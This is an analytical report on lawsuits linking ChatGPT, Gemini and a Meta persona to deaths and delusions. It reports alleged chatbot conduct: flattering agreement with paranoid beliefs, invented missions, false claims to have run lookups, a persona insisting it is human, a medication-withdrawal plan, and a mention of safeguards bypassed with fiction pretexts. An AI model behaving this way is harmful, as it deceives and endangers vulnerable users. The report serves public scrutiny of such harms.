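The Brooks, Irwin and Madden cases involve no death, but the plaintiffs describe much the same product. Brooks, a 48-year-old in Ontario with no earlier mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years before it drew him into delusions that damaged his finances and reputation. Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, came to see ChatGPT as an "AI brother" and believed he had found a way to travel faster than light. He spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025 and lost his home, according to Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc.*. Madden, a 32-year-old in North Carolina, alleges delusions and suicidal thoughts.

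The survivors could be valuable witnesses because they can testify about what they believed, why they kept typing and what made them stop, and doctors can examine them. In the death cases, lawyers have to infer the person's beliefs and motives from the logs.

Their experiences also show that the alleged features do not always lead to death. The lawsuits cannot show how often the features cause harm, because people sue only when something has gone badly wrong. Social Media Victims Law Center cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of active users, about 1.2 million people, have conversations each week that include suicidal planning or intent. Among that many people, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Lawyers therefore cannot rely on the number of cases and need evidence from each person's chats and life.

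### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has said little in public about these five people. When the first seven suits were filed in November 2025, it called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. After Gray sued, it said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments with the help of mental health clinicians. In February 2026, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

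That last point is fair, since the record of Ceccanti's final weeks has gaps. But it applies to both sides, and OpenAI holds the most important missing evidence.

The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the company to use the same defences in every case, probably including the First Amendment. If its answer to the Raines' lawsuit is a guide, it will also argue that the deaths had other causes. It could cite Shamblin's suicidal thoughts in high school, Gordon's treatment or the clinicians who released Ceccanti. The argument that an under-age user lacked a parent's consent could apply to Lacey but not to the four adults.

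## Delusions that ended in deaths, with ChatGPT and with Gemini

Joe Ceccanti's widow alleges that his delusions grew out of his conversations with ChatGPT. Two other cases show in more detail how delusions can develop, because people outside the lawsuits have seen many of the conversations.

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT about supposed plots against him. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 2 October. His father alleges that Google's Gemini acted as his conscious, loving wife and sent him on armed missions to free it.

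### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Soelberg worked in the technology industry until 2021. Hagens Berman, his estate's law firm, describes his life before 2018 as "normal". That year he divorced and moved in with his mother, and police reports from late 2018 on describe heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it cannot have started his decline.

In October 2024 Soelberg began posting videos that compared chatbots, and he later shared many of his ChatGPT conversations on YouTube and Instagram. He called the chatbot Bobby, considered it his best friend and believed they would meet again in the afterlife. The videos are unusually useful as evidence because no lawyer selected them, though Soelberg may have left out replies that contradicted him.

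The table groups some of the exchanges by subject, since their order is unclear.

| What Soelberg raised | How ChatGPT replied | What the reply added |
|---|---|---|
| New packaging on a bottle of vodka, which he took as a sign of poisoning | Said it fitted a covert attempt to kill him | A motive and a method of concealment |
| His mother putting drugs in his car's air vents | Accepted the story | Support for a belief about a real person |
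| Possible hidden messages on a receipt for Chinese food | Agreed fully and recommended a detailed analysis | A link between the symbols, his mother and a demon |
| Whether he was losing his mind | Said he was sane | A "near zero" rating for his risk of delusion |

Soelberg suspected that a receipt contained a hidden message, and ChatGPT connected it to Suzanne Adams, the woman he lived with. It also prompted him to test whether she was a spy. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

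The near-zero rating had no clinical basis, but it sounded like a professional assessment and could have discouraged him from seeking a real one. *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*, from 860 AM The Answer, quotes a similar reply from his estate's complaint, in which ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and his vigilance was "fully justified".

ChatGPT also seems to have introduced some of the grander ideas. In an exchange that Hagens Berman published, Soelberg wrote that he had kept resisting its claims that he was a genius with supernatural powers of observation. He preferred to credit God. ChatGPT replied with a story about a thousand people walking down a street. Almost none of them look up, but one notices some equipment, recognises it as surveillance and connects it to a divine command. ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was that person.

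According to the Adams complaint, as reported by Carrier Management (2025), he came to believe that he had made ChatGPT conscious and that he had a "divine instrument system" implanted in his neck and brain. The complaint says ChatGPT kept him engaged, apparently for hours at a time. His own estate puts the total at hundreds of hours over several months.

His estate also alleges that ChatGPT could build on information from earlier conversations. If so, ChatGPT could have endorsed a belief in one chat and treated it as an established fact in a later one. The saved notes would show how often this happened. Soelberg could have produced much the same effect without the memory feature by repeating his beliefs at the start of each chat.

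Hagens Berman claims that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill his mother. The exchanges it quotes support the narrower claim that ChatGPT endorsed the beliefs that made other people seem dangerous to him.

### Jonathan Gavalas

Gavalas ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. About two weeks after Gavalas died, his father, Joel, found the Gemini logs on his son's computer. They came to 2,000 printed pages. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) draws on the transcripts as well as the father's complaint, so some of this account does not depend on the family's lawyers alone.

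He began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He was estranged from his wife, and when he told Gemini he was upset about their problems, it gave sympathetic replies. He and Gemini went on to discuss whether AI could be sentient.

Gavalas's family says the chatbot's tone changed after he started using Gemini Live, its voice version. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the complaint alleges that Gemini began talking as though it were deflecting asteroids from the Earth, and took on a persona he had not requested. But Gavalas gave the chatbot its name, Xia. Gemini came to call him its husband and "my king". The full logs should show whether he named it before or after the romance began.

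In August he asked whether they were role-playing. Gemini allegedly said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response", according to *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026). Dissociation is a psychiatric term for feeling detached from oneself or from reality. Gemini should have confirmed that his doubt was right, but its reply treated the doubt as a symptom.

Jargon found several occasions when Gemini did tell Gavalas that it was a language model engaged in fictional role-play, and it sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed anyway.

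By September the story was that Gemini needed a robotic body so that it and Gavalas could be together. On 29 September, Gavalas, armed with knives, drove to a site near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck that, according to Gemini, would be carrying a humanoid robot. He had allegedly been told to leave no witnesses, but no truck arrived.

Its absence should have counted against the story, but Gemini allegedly called off the mission and told Gavalas that the Department of Homeland Security had spotted him, according to Peter Beck, a reporter for the legal news site Court Watch. Gavalas also sent Gemini a photo of a car's number plate, and it claimed to have looked up the plate and found that the car belonged to agents who had followed him home.

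Two days later, Gemini sent him to fetch a medical mannequin from a storage facility and gave him a door code. When the code did not work, Gemini again responded that the mission had been compromised. Such explanations made each failure seem to prove that he had powerful enemies. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, argues that the real addresses also made the story more convincing, because Gavalas could go and see the buildings.

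After the plan for a body failed, Gemini allegedly began to describe his death as a way to join it in a digital world. He told Gemini several times that he was afraid and worried about his family. In their final conversation, Gemini referred him to a crisis line a couple of times, but earlier that day it had urged him on.

According to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* (2026), the complaint covers seven weeks. That is much shorter than Soelberg's months with ChatGPT.

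### Voice, a paid upgrade and automatic memory

Gavalas's family blames the voice feature in particular. Gemini Live is designed to detect emotion in a user's voice and respond in kind, which Google calls "affective dialog". When Gavalas first turned on the voice, he called it creepy and "way too real".

Voice could strengthen a delusion. A warm tone adds to the impression that somebody is there, and speaking is easier than typing, so conversations may run longer. Google has said that people talk to Gemini for longer by voice. Listeners also have less chance to reread a strange claim and notice a contradiction. Jargon describes a paper in which researchers in Germany and Denmark suggest that moving from text to voice may further blur the boundary between humans and chatbots and worsen psychological harm. Their argument is theoretical, and Soelberg's posted exchanges show that text can also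 feed an elaborate delusion.

Around the same time, Gavalas also upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's latest model. Such an upgrade can change both the model and the features around it, so a later shift in tone could come from either.

Google also made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent in August 2025. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Chow that this was a potential factor. With automatic memory, Gemini could have carried the marriage and the missions into new chats without any effort from Gavalas. It is unclear which details Gemini saved about him.

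The three changes came so close together that the family's timeline cannot show whether voice was the cause. The logs could help narrow down the cause if they record which exchanges were spoken, which model produced each reply and which saved notes that model received.

### The two cases compared

| Question | Soelberg | Gavalas |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the persona? | He named it Bobby; the rest apparently grew from ChatGPT's default manner | He named it Xia; his family says he never requested the persona |
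| What did the product remember? | Details from earlier conversations (alleged) | Unknown; Google had just made memory automatic |
| How long and how often did they talk? | Months; hundreds of hours (alleged) | About seven weeks; 2,000 printed pages |
| Who else knew? | His family was unaware of the danger (alleged), though he posted chats publicly | His father knew he used Gemini, but found the logs only after his death |
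| What prolonged use? | Friendship, flattery and a divine mission | Romance, voice and a new mission after each failure (alleged) |
| Could a minor get in? | Adult | Adult |
| What did monitoring do? | Did not end the conversations or direct him to professional help (alleged) | Flagged 38 messages without restricting his account (alleged) |
| What did the model say? | Confirmed plots against him and praised his insight | Professed love, invented missions and presented death as a reunion (alleged) |

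Soelberg brought most of his suspicions to ChatGPT, which confirmed and elaborated them. Gemini allegedly invented much of Gavalas's story, including the truck, the door code and the agents in the car. A model trained to challenge implausible claims might have helped Soelberg, but Gavalas would also have needed one that didn't make such claims itself.

Both failures suggest a fault in the model. Neither man had to choose a fictional character to get these replies, and a model that agrees with paranoid claims or falsely claims to trace number plates could do the same in another product. The deployment could still have limited the harm. For example, Google could have blocked Gemini from claiming to have run searches when it hadn't.

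Both men also lost people who might have corrected them. Soelberg lived with his mother, who was best placed to contradict ChatGPT, but once it agreed with his belief that she was poisoning him, he would have put little trust in her reassurance.

Gavalas was close to his parents and his sister, and he worked with his father, Joel. He once told Joel that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real, which Joel found odd but not alarming. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a foreign agent and to cut off contact with him. In late September, Gavalas suddenly quit his job, which ended their daily contact at work.

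Police arrested Gavalas in January 2025 on a charge of domestic violence against his wife, to which he pleaded not guilty. In September he agreed to have no contact with her, stay away from weapons and take an anger management course, after which prosecutors would drop the case. The conditions were meant to protect her, but the ban on contact also made her unlikely to notice that he was becoming ill. The complaint alleges that in the following weeks Gemini pushed him to buy guns illegally.

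### The idea of a shared delusion

One person can take on another's delusion, a pattern that the French doctors Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described in 1877 as *folie à deux*, or madness shared by two. Typically, one person is ill and the other is close to them, dependent on them and cut off from other people. The second person gradually accepts the belief, and their agreement makes the first more certain. Separating the two often helps the second person, while the first usually needs treatment.

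A chatbot can take part in a similar loop without having an illness or needing to believe anything. The user states a suspicion, and the model agrees and adds a detail. The user takes the agreement as confirmation and mentions the detail in the next message. The model's next reply then builds on a more elaborate version of the belief, written partly in the model's own words. Memory can carry the result into a new conversation.

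*Technological folie à deux* (2025), by Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues, proposes that this loop arises from tendencies in both the chatbot and the user. Chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt to what they have already said. Some people with mental illness have trouble testing their beliefs against reality, and may have few other people to ask. These tendencies can reinforce each other even when neither is extreme.

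A small calculation shows why constant agreement can mislead. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his mother is poisoning him, and he consults a careful adviser who agrees with 90% of true suspicions and 10% of false ones. The odds change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(agrees if true) / P(agrees if false)

The adviser's agreement multiplies the odds by nine, raising the probability from 1% to about 8%. If three such advisers independently agreed, it would rise to about 88%. A chatbot that agrees with every suspicion is equally likely to agree whether the suspicion is true or false, so its agreement should not change the odds. But a man who mistakes it for a careful adviser, and counts three replies as three independent opinions, could wrongly raise his estimate from 1% to about 88%.

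The petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco Superior Court mentions aberrant salience, the idea that ordinary things can seem intensely meaningful to someone developing psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). A new bottle or a restaurant receipt can feel like a message. The petition argues that chatbots may make this worse. ChatGPT gave Soelberg a reason to take a new bottle seriously, when a friend might have said that the shop had changed its packaging.

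The comparison with *folie à deux* is loose in one respect. In the traditional account, the delusion starts with the person who is ill and spreads to someone who was well. If Soelberg's delusions came first, he was the source and ChatGPT reflected them back. The Gavalas complaint describes something closer to the reverse, in which the chatbot produced the false beliefs and the man adopted them.

### Was the illness already under way?

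A sceptic would answer that the chatbots supplied only the content of these delusions. People with psychosis have long built delusions from the technology around them, including radio, television and computer chips, and nobody concludes that radio causes psychosis. Someone becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from others and talk to a chatbot for hours. The long conversations would then be a symptom of the illness, even though they came before the death.

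The objection is strongest in Soelberg's case because, given his long decline, he might have come to fear his mother even without ChatGPT. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who commented on his chats, saw common psychotic themes in them, including persecution and a special mission.

It is harder to apply to Gavalas. His father said he had no known mental health problems, and Jargon found no documented history of any. But he was under obvious strain from the breakdown of his marriage and the criminal case, and a first psychotic episode can occur at 36. If the complaint is right about the asteroids and the missions, Gemini was at least shaping his beliefs very early on.

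Even if the illness came first, the content of the delusions can determine whether someone dies. A man who thinks strangers are watching him is in distress, but he may attack the woman downstairs if he thinks she is poisoning him. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can also examine a man's receipt and tell him it contains references to his mother.

Medical records, messages to friends and searches from before each man's first long conversations with a chatbot would help show when he became ill. Controlled studies can measure how models reply to delusional users, but they cannot determine when either man's illness began.

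### Google's reply

Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play. It said that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line "many times". Google also said that its models generally handle such conversations well but are not perfect.

The transcripts partly support this, since Gemini described the story as fiction several times. But by late September Gavalas had left his job and driven to an airport with knives. He was plainly acting on the story, and it was no longer enough for Gemini to give a disclaimer and then another mission.

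Google also said in its motion to dismiss that Gemini once tried to end the conversation out of concern for his safety, and that he replied that it had misunderstood him. Beck's report does not say how Gemini treated that answer. A safeguard offers little protection if the user can cancel it with an explanation, because a user who believes the story has a strong reason to talk the chatbot out of stopping.

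Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, told Chow that Google's safety testing for Gemini 2.5 had not covered manipulation or psychosis. He said Google had tested later versions for manipulation, but only minimally. Google says it works with medical and mental health professionals on its safeguards.

Joel Gavalas's lawsuit is in federal court in northern California. On 15 May 2026, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In June, Gavalas's lawyers answered that Gemini's outputs are not speech and that the First Amendment does not protect a dangerously designed product (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide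 case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). The judge had not ruled when Beck described the motion.

If the court follows Judge Conway's approach in the Garcia case, the voice feature and the lack of an effective way to stop the conversation would be easier to challenge than the words of the missions, though the missions are the most striking part of the complaint.

### A victim who never used ChatGPT

Soelberg's case led to two lawsuits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. Edelson PC (2026), the bank's law firm, describes the suit as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide and the first wrongful death suit of its kind to name Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. The bank is also suing Sam Altman and OpenAI's employees and investors, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025).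 On 29 December, Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, filed a separate suit in federal court.

Unlike the users in these cases, Adams never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use and never typed a prompt, so OpenAI cannot easily argue that she misused ChatGPT or ignored its warnings. Her mental health is not at issue either. California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors*, a 1969 case about a car, partly because bystanders have no chance to inspect the product or avoid it.

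Causation is harder to prove, because Adams's son killed her deliberately and OpenAI can argue that he alone was responsible. The estate would need to show that violence against someone like Adams was a foreseeable result of how ChatGPT behaved. Exchanges in which ChatGPT agreed that she was poisoning him would help, because they show who was in danger and why.

Warning the user may also fail to protect a victim who is someone else. A notice on Soelberg's screen might have done nothing for his mother, who needed protection from him. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI is not a therapist, and a chatbot company with such a duty would have to identify dangerous users among hundreds of millions. But *Tarasoff* shows that California law sometimes requires protection for people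 outside the conversation.

Soelberg's estate is suing on behalf of the person who used ChatGPT and killed someone, so OpenAI can use his own conduct against the claim. But because the estate is suing over his suicide, it does not have to explain why a company should be liable for violence against a third person.

OpenAI asked the federal court to leave the matter to the state courts, but Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that the two deaths did not necessarily raise the same question. One question is whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death, and the other is whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused her son's. One jury could therefore find OpenAI liable for one death while another jury clears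 it of the other.

Hagens Berman lists the ruling as a denied motion to dismiss, which overstates the victory. The ruling meant only that the federal suit did not have to wait for the state one. The bank's suit remains part of the coordinated ChatGPT proceeding.

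## Deaths in which some of these features were missing

Sewell Setzer, Zane Shamblin and Jonathan Gavalas each spent weeks or months talking with a chatbot that said it loved them, while the people close to them knew little about what it wrote. When a strong persona, long use and secrecy occur together, it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Five other cases help because, in most of them, at least one of the usual features was weak or missing.

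### A persona that claimed to be real

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey, died on 28 March 2025, three days after he fell while hurrying to a train. He was on his way to New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a character Meta created for its messaging apps. It had flirted with him, told him repeatedly that it was a real woman and given him an address.

The public account comes from a Reuters investigation published that August, which reported that the whole transcript ran to about a thousand words, or two or three pages. Gavalas's exchanges with Gemini filled 2,000 pages. A chat as short as the one Reuters described fits in a model's context window, so Meta's product could keep the character's story consistent without saved notes. It is unclear whether the product saved any.

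Wongbandue was not isolated in the usual sense either. He lived with his wife, and his family tried to talk him out of the trip on the day he left. But they did not know he was going to meet a chatbot.

His health probably explains why so few messages were enough. He had survived a stroke years earlier, had begun having episodes of confusion in early 2025 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. A notice at the top of the chat said the messages were AI-generated, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen and later ones contradicted it.

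Without the invitation, the 76-year-old man would have had no reason to rush for a train to New York that evening, although he was confused and might have fallen on any outing.

Reuters also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. The passage that caused the most outrage allowed romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed it after Reuters asked about it. The rules also did not stop a character from telling an adult that it was real or from suggesting a meeting, which mattered more in Wongbandue's case. They did not require chatbots to give accurate information, and they listed an answer recommending crystals for advanced cancer as acceptable.

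Meta controlled both the persona and the rules, and it could have used the system prompt to prohibit the chatbot from claiming to be human. On the working test, this looks mainly like a fault in the deployment. The omission does not prove that the rules caused the replies, since a model trained on human conversation may claim to be human without permission.

Meta's response concentrated on teenagers. It said it would train its chatbots to avoid inappropriate romance and discussions of self-harm with teenagers, and would limit teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. None of this would have protected Wongbandue. In November 2025, New York began requiring companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that the chatbot is not human, but that would not have done much in a chat of a thousand words.

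### Philosophy with a 15-year-old

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His father, Charbel Habib, sued OpenAI in October, and the suit is now before Judge Ethan Schulman with the other coordinated ChatGPT cases. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, describes Mathias as a healthy boy at the top of his class, with no history of mental health problems. His father attributes the death to "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months".

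According to the San Francisco Focal's account of the lawsuit, Mathias began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. He was probably 12 or 13 then, close to OpenAI's minimum age of 13. The tone allegedly changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, and ChatGPT began to act as a philosophy mentor and introduce existential ideas. His father counted 32 uses of the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, in three sessions.

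In late March Mathias allegedly began expressing suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The family says that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. On the day he died, he told it that he wanted social media posts to appear after his death, and it allegedly helped him schedule them.

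A mentor is a persona of sorts, but a much weaker one than the Daenerys character or Gemini's "Xia". How much Mathias used ChatGPT is harder to judge. Three sessions could have lasted ten minutes or several hours each. Mathias's father speaks of a few conversations, while Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, refers to "months of philosophical conversations". It is also unclear whether ChatGPT saved anything about Mathias. The mentor's role could have continued through saved notes, or because Mathias went back to an old chat.

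He does not seem to have been isolated. He was the youngest of five siblings, a keen hiker and photographer, and his family knew he used ChatGPT but saw no reason to worry. But as in the other cases, nobody around him seems to have known how the conversations had changed.

His lawyers call the turn to philosophy "unprompted", which is hard to reconcile with the allegation that it followed his own remark about a book. The Stoics wrote a great deal about death, so a boy who asks about them will read about it in almost any reference work. The word count is also weak evidence, since "flourishing" is an optimistic term. The logs should show who first connected these ideas to his own life, and what ChatGPT replied when he asked whether to end it.

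According to Tech Justice Law, a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for the death. That makes some other explanations less likely, but teenagers often hide distress, so it does not establish that ChatGPT was the cause. One of his paintings has an inscription about a flourishing mind that suffers, which suggests that the ideas mattered to him outside the chats, though it doesn't show where he first got them.

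Most of the ChatGPT suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as the default model in August 2025 and withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026. A newer model therefore probably wrote the late March replies in this case. By then, OpenAI had also introduced parental controls and started estimating users' ages.

The headline of a report by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, gives the allegation by Matias Habib's family that ChatGPT knew he was a minor and failed to intervene. If the company's records confirm this, the problem was failing to act on his age rather than failing to detect it.

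### Advice about drugs and medication

Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, died of an overdose in May 2025. His family sued OpenAI a year later, alleging that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a dangerous combination of substances on the day of the overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

As far as is known, the teenager had not fallen in love with ChatGPT or given it a character to play, but he did have a long history with it. His parents say he asked it questions he was afraid to ask elsewhere, Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. They allege that it built on earlier conversations instead of treating each question separately.

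The news site SFGate, which reported on the chats in January 2026, found that ChatGPT had refused to advise Nelson about drugs in late 2023. Over the next 18 months it became more willing to answer, sometimes enthusiastically. One reason may be that the model itself became more permissive, since OpenAI released GPT-4o during that period. Earlier chats or saved notes may also have made drug use look like a normal topic for this user, or Nelson may have learned how to phrase his questions.

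Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking each version of the model his last questions, first in a new account and then with his history restored. If the new account got the same advice, memory would explain little of it.

SFGate also reported that Nelson had told his mother about his drug use shortly before he died, and that she had taken him to a clinic. So she knew about the danger, but not how much guidance he was getting from ChatGPT.

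The epilepsy case shows even less sign of a relationship. A 31-year-old Chinese woman living in Seattle felt that her anti-seizure medication slowed her thinking and asked ChatGPT about lowering the dose. Her logs reportedly show that it encouraged her and drew up a several-week plan that ended with her taking no medication. She died of a seizure in February 2026.

Her parents sued in a California court that October. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Pennsylvania made a similar complaint about Character.AI's supposed doctors, but in that case the chatbot claimed a professional title. A chatbot's plan for stopping medication can do harm even if the chatbot claims no such title.

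If the parents' account is right, unsafe advice is enough to explain how ChatGPT contributed to this death. The plan would have been just as dangerous if the woman had asked for it once and never opened ChatGPT again. Doctors sometimes withdraw such drugs gradually, but they first judge whether the patient can do without them, and they watch for seizures as the dose falls. A schedule that looks sensible can therefore still be dangerous for the person following it. A safer reply would have explained the risk and referred her back to her prescriber.

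OpenAI could respond that she already wanted to take less of her medication, and that some people with epilepsy die of seizures even while taking theirs. Her medical records would help assess the second point. The strength of the first point depends on whether she would have stopped completely without a plan that made stopping seem safe.

Advice explains much of Nelson's death, though perhaps not all of it. His parents say he had come to trust the chatbot, and a familiar, encouraging tone may have made its recommendations more persuasive. But the recommendation they allege would have been unsafe even for someone who had never used the chatbot before.

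OpenAI could defend itself in advice cases by citing *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. Judge Conway's distinction in the Garcia case between an app's design and its content would partly support this defense, because the harm in advice cases comes from the words. The families' best answer may be that ChatGPT's replies were closer to a consultation than to a book, since it wrote a schedule for one user who had just described her illness.

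Bernard and Hendrix noted that the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 cited dangerous medical advice as one example of harm. The suits rely mainly on the claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety. This avoids some of the difficulty, because a state can challenge a company's promises without treating each answer as a defective product.

### The Florida State University shooting

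On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded several other people. According to chat logs, the accused had asked ChatGPT about weapons and when to carry out the attack, and was still using it shortly before the shooting.

Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Reese Gourley, who was among the wounded, later sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall have each filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* in the same court, apparently over the same shooting.

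OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the widow's suit. It argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In that summary, she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, while in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she alleges that ChatGPT helped to plan it.

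Encouragement would be a fault of tone and agreement, much like ChatGPT's support for Stein-Erik Soelberg's suspicions. But a chatbot can help with planning just by answering practical questions correctly, even if the user has shown no emotional attachment.

The strength of OpenAI's first argument depends on what the gunman typed. A hunter or a novelist could ask a single question about a weapon, and a plan might be visible only to someone who read all the questions together. The argument is weaker if he stated his intention outright, though OpenAI could still say that no employee saw the message. In the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, by contrast, OpenAI had banned the killer's account months before the attack.

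The widow can support her duty-to-warn argument with Conway's reasoning in the Garcia case about people who create a foreseeable risk. Conway's ruling does not bind the judge in Tallahassee, but it also applied Florida law. OpenAI will probably answer that the gunman created the risk. The widow also argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

The court had apparently not ruled on OpenAI's motion by early December 2026. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) describes a ruling in a separate case that is easy to mistake for one on the motion. That ruling decided where Florida's own consumer-protection suit against the company should proceed, not whether OpenAI is responsible for the shooting.

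Lawyers for Morales's family have said that the gunman was in "constant communication" with ChatGPT. That suggests heavy use, but it doesn't show how long the sessions lasted, what ChatGPT remembered or whether he regarded it as a companion. Much of the information he wanted might have been available through an ordinary search. To show that ChatGPT made a difference, the plaintiffs will probably need to produce replies that combined that information, adapted it to his plan or encouraged him.

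### Which features a case can lack

The entries below distinguish between features that seem to have been absent and features that nobody has documented. Most of the entries other than Wongbandue's are based on allegations.

| Case | Persona | Memory | Long sessions | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wongbandue | Present; created by Meta | Unknown, but hardly needed | Absent; about a thousand words in total | Mostly absent; his family tried to stop him |
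| Habib | Weak; a philosophy mentor | Unknown | Unknown; three sessions described | Apparently absent, but nobody knew about the chats |
| Nelson | No character known; an encouraging tone | Present | Unknown; regular use over 18 months | Partial; his mother knew about the drugs |
| Woman with epilepsy | None known | Unknown | Unknown; a plan lasting weeks | Unknown |
| Florida State University | None known | Unknown | Unknown; "constant communication" | Unknown |

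Wongbandue's case shows that a death can be linked to a chatbot without long sessions or an isolated user. The epilepsy case suggests that a persona isn't necessary either, since a plain assistant could have given the same advice. It is harder to show this for memory because so few stored entries are public. Wongbandue's case comes closest, because his whole chat was short enough for the model to process at once without needing stored memory.

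A feature may increase the risk of death even if some deaths occur without it. Smoking is the main cause of lung cancer, though people who have never smoked sometimes get it. The five cases cannot show how much a devoted persona or hours of conversation increase the risk.

"Linked" is also a low standard, because a family or a lawyer usually makes the link. If Habib really had only a few conversations, then either brief use of a chatbot can be dangerous for a healthy teenager, or something else played a larger part in his death. His case is not strong evidence that brief use is dangerous until someone has properly examined other possible causes.

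The epilepsy death best fits a model-level failure. A model that would plan the withdrawal of essential medication could do so in a pharmacy's app as easily as in ChatGPT, with no memory and in a single session. Nelson's death partly fits, but how well depends on whether a new account would have received the same advice. In Habib's case, the drift into dark philosophy may have depended on the earlier conversation, but when the chatbot helped a boy schedule posts for after his death, it failed to respond properly to one plain statement.

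The shooting is harder to classify. Accurate answers to ordinary questions are not a fault in themselves, and the danger may have been apparent only across many messages, where monitoring would need to detect it. If ChatGPT answered questions that openly described an attack, the model failed too. Such failures are not limited to OpenAI. In October 2025, an 18-year-old killed his mother in Wales. DeepSeek's chatbot had at first refused to advise him about weapons, but answered when he claimed to be writing a book about serial killers. Adam Raine had got past ChatGPT's safeguards with a similar story about a fictional character.

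The same remedy would therefore not have worked in all five cases. A rule against characters claiming to be human might have kept Wongbandue at home, but it would not have helped the woman with epilepsy. She needed a model that refused to write the plan, or a separate check that blocked the reply.

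## Which features recurred across the cases

Families, lawyers or journalists have linked deaths to the chatbot conversations of the sixteen users below. Each user has one row, so Suzanne Adams's death appears under her son's name, and the Florida State University row covers the gunman's use of ChatGPT.

"Documented" means that someone outside the lawsuit, such as a journalist, has seen the chats or account data, or that the user or the company made the fact public. "Alleged" means the fact comes from relatives, their lawyers or a complaint. "Absent" means the available description of the case suggests the feature was not present, and "unknown" means nobody has published a specific fact either way. A general claim that GPT-4o remembered its users does not count as an allegation about any particular user.

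The columns have these meanings:

- **Persona:** the chatbot had a name or kept up a role, such as friend, lover or mentor.
- **Memory:** the product carried saved information about the user into later conversations.
- **Long sessions:** one conversation, or one day's use, lasted several hours.
- **Isolation:** the user withdrew from people close to them or came to distrust them.
- **Prompts to continue:** replies or notifications invited the user to keep talking or come back.
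- **Minor:** the user was under 18.
- **Alerts without action:** automated monitoring flagged messages and the company did not step in.
- **Unsafe content:** a reply encouraged or assisted something dangerous, fed a false belief, or was sexual towards a child.

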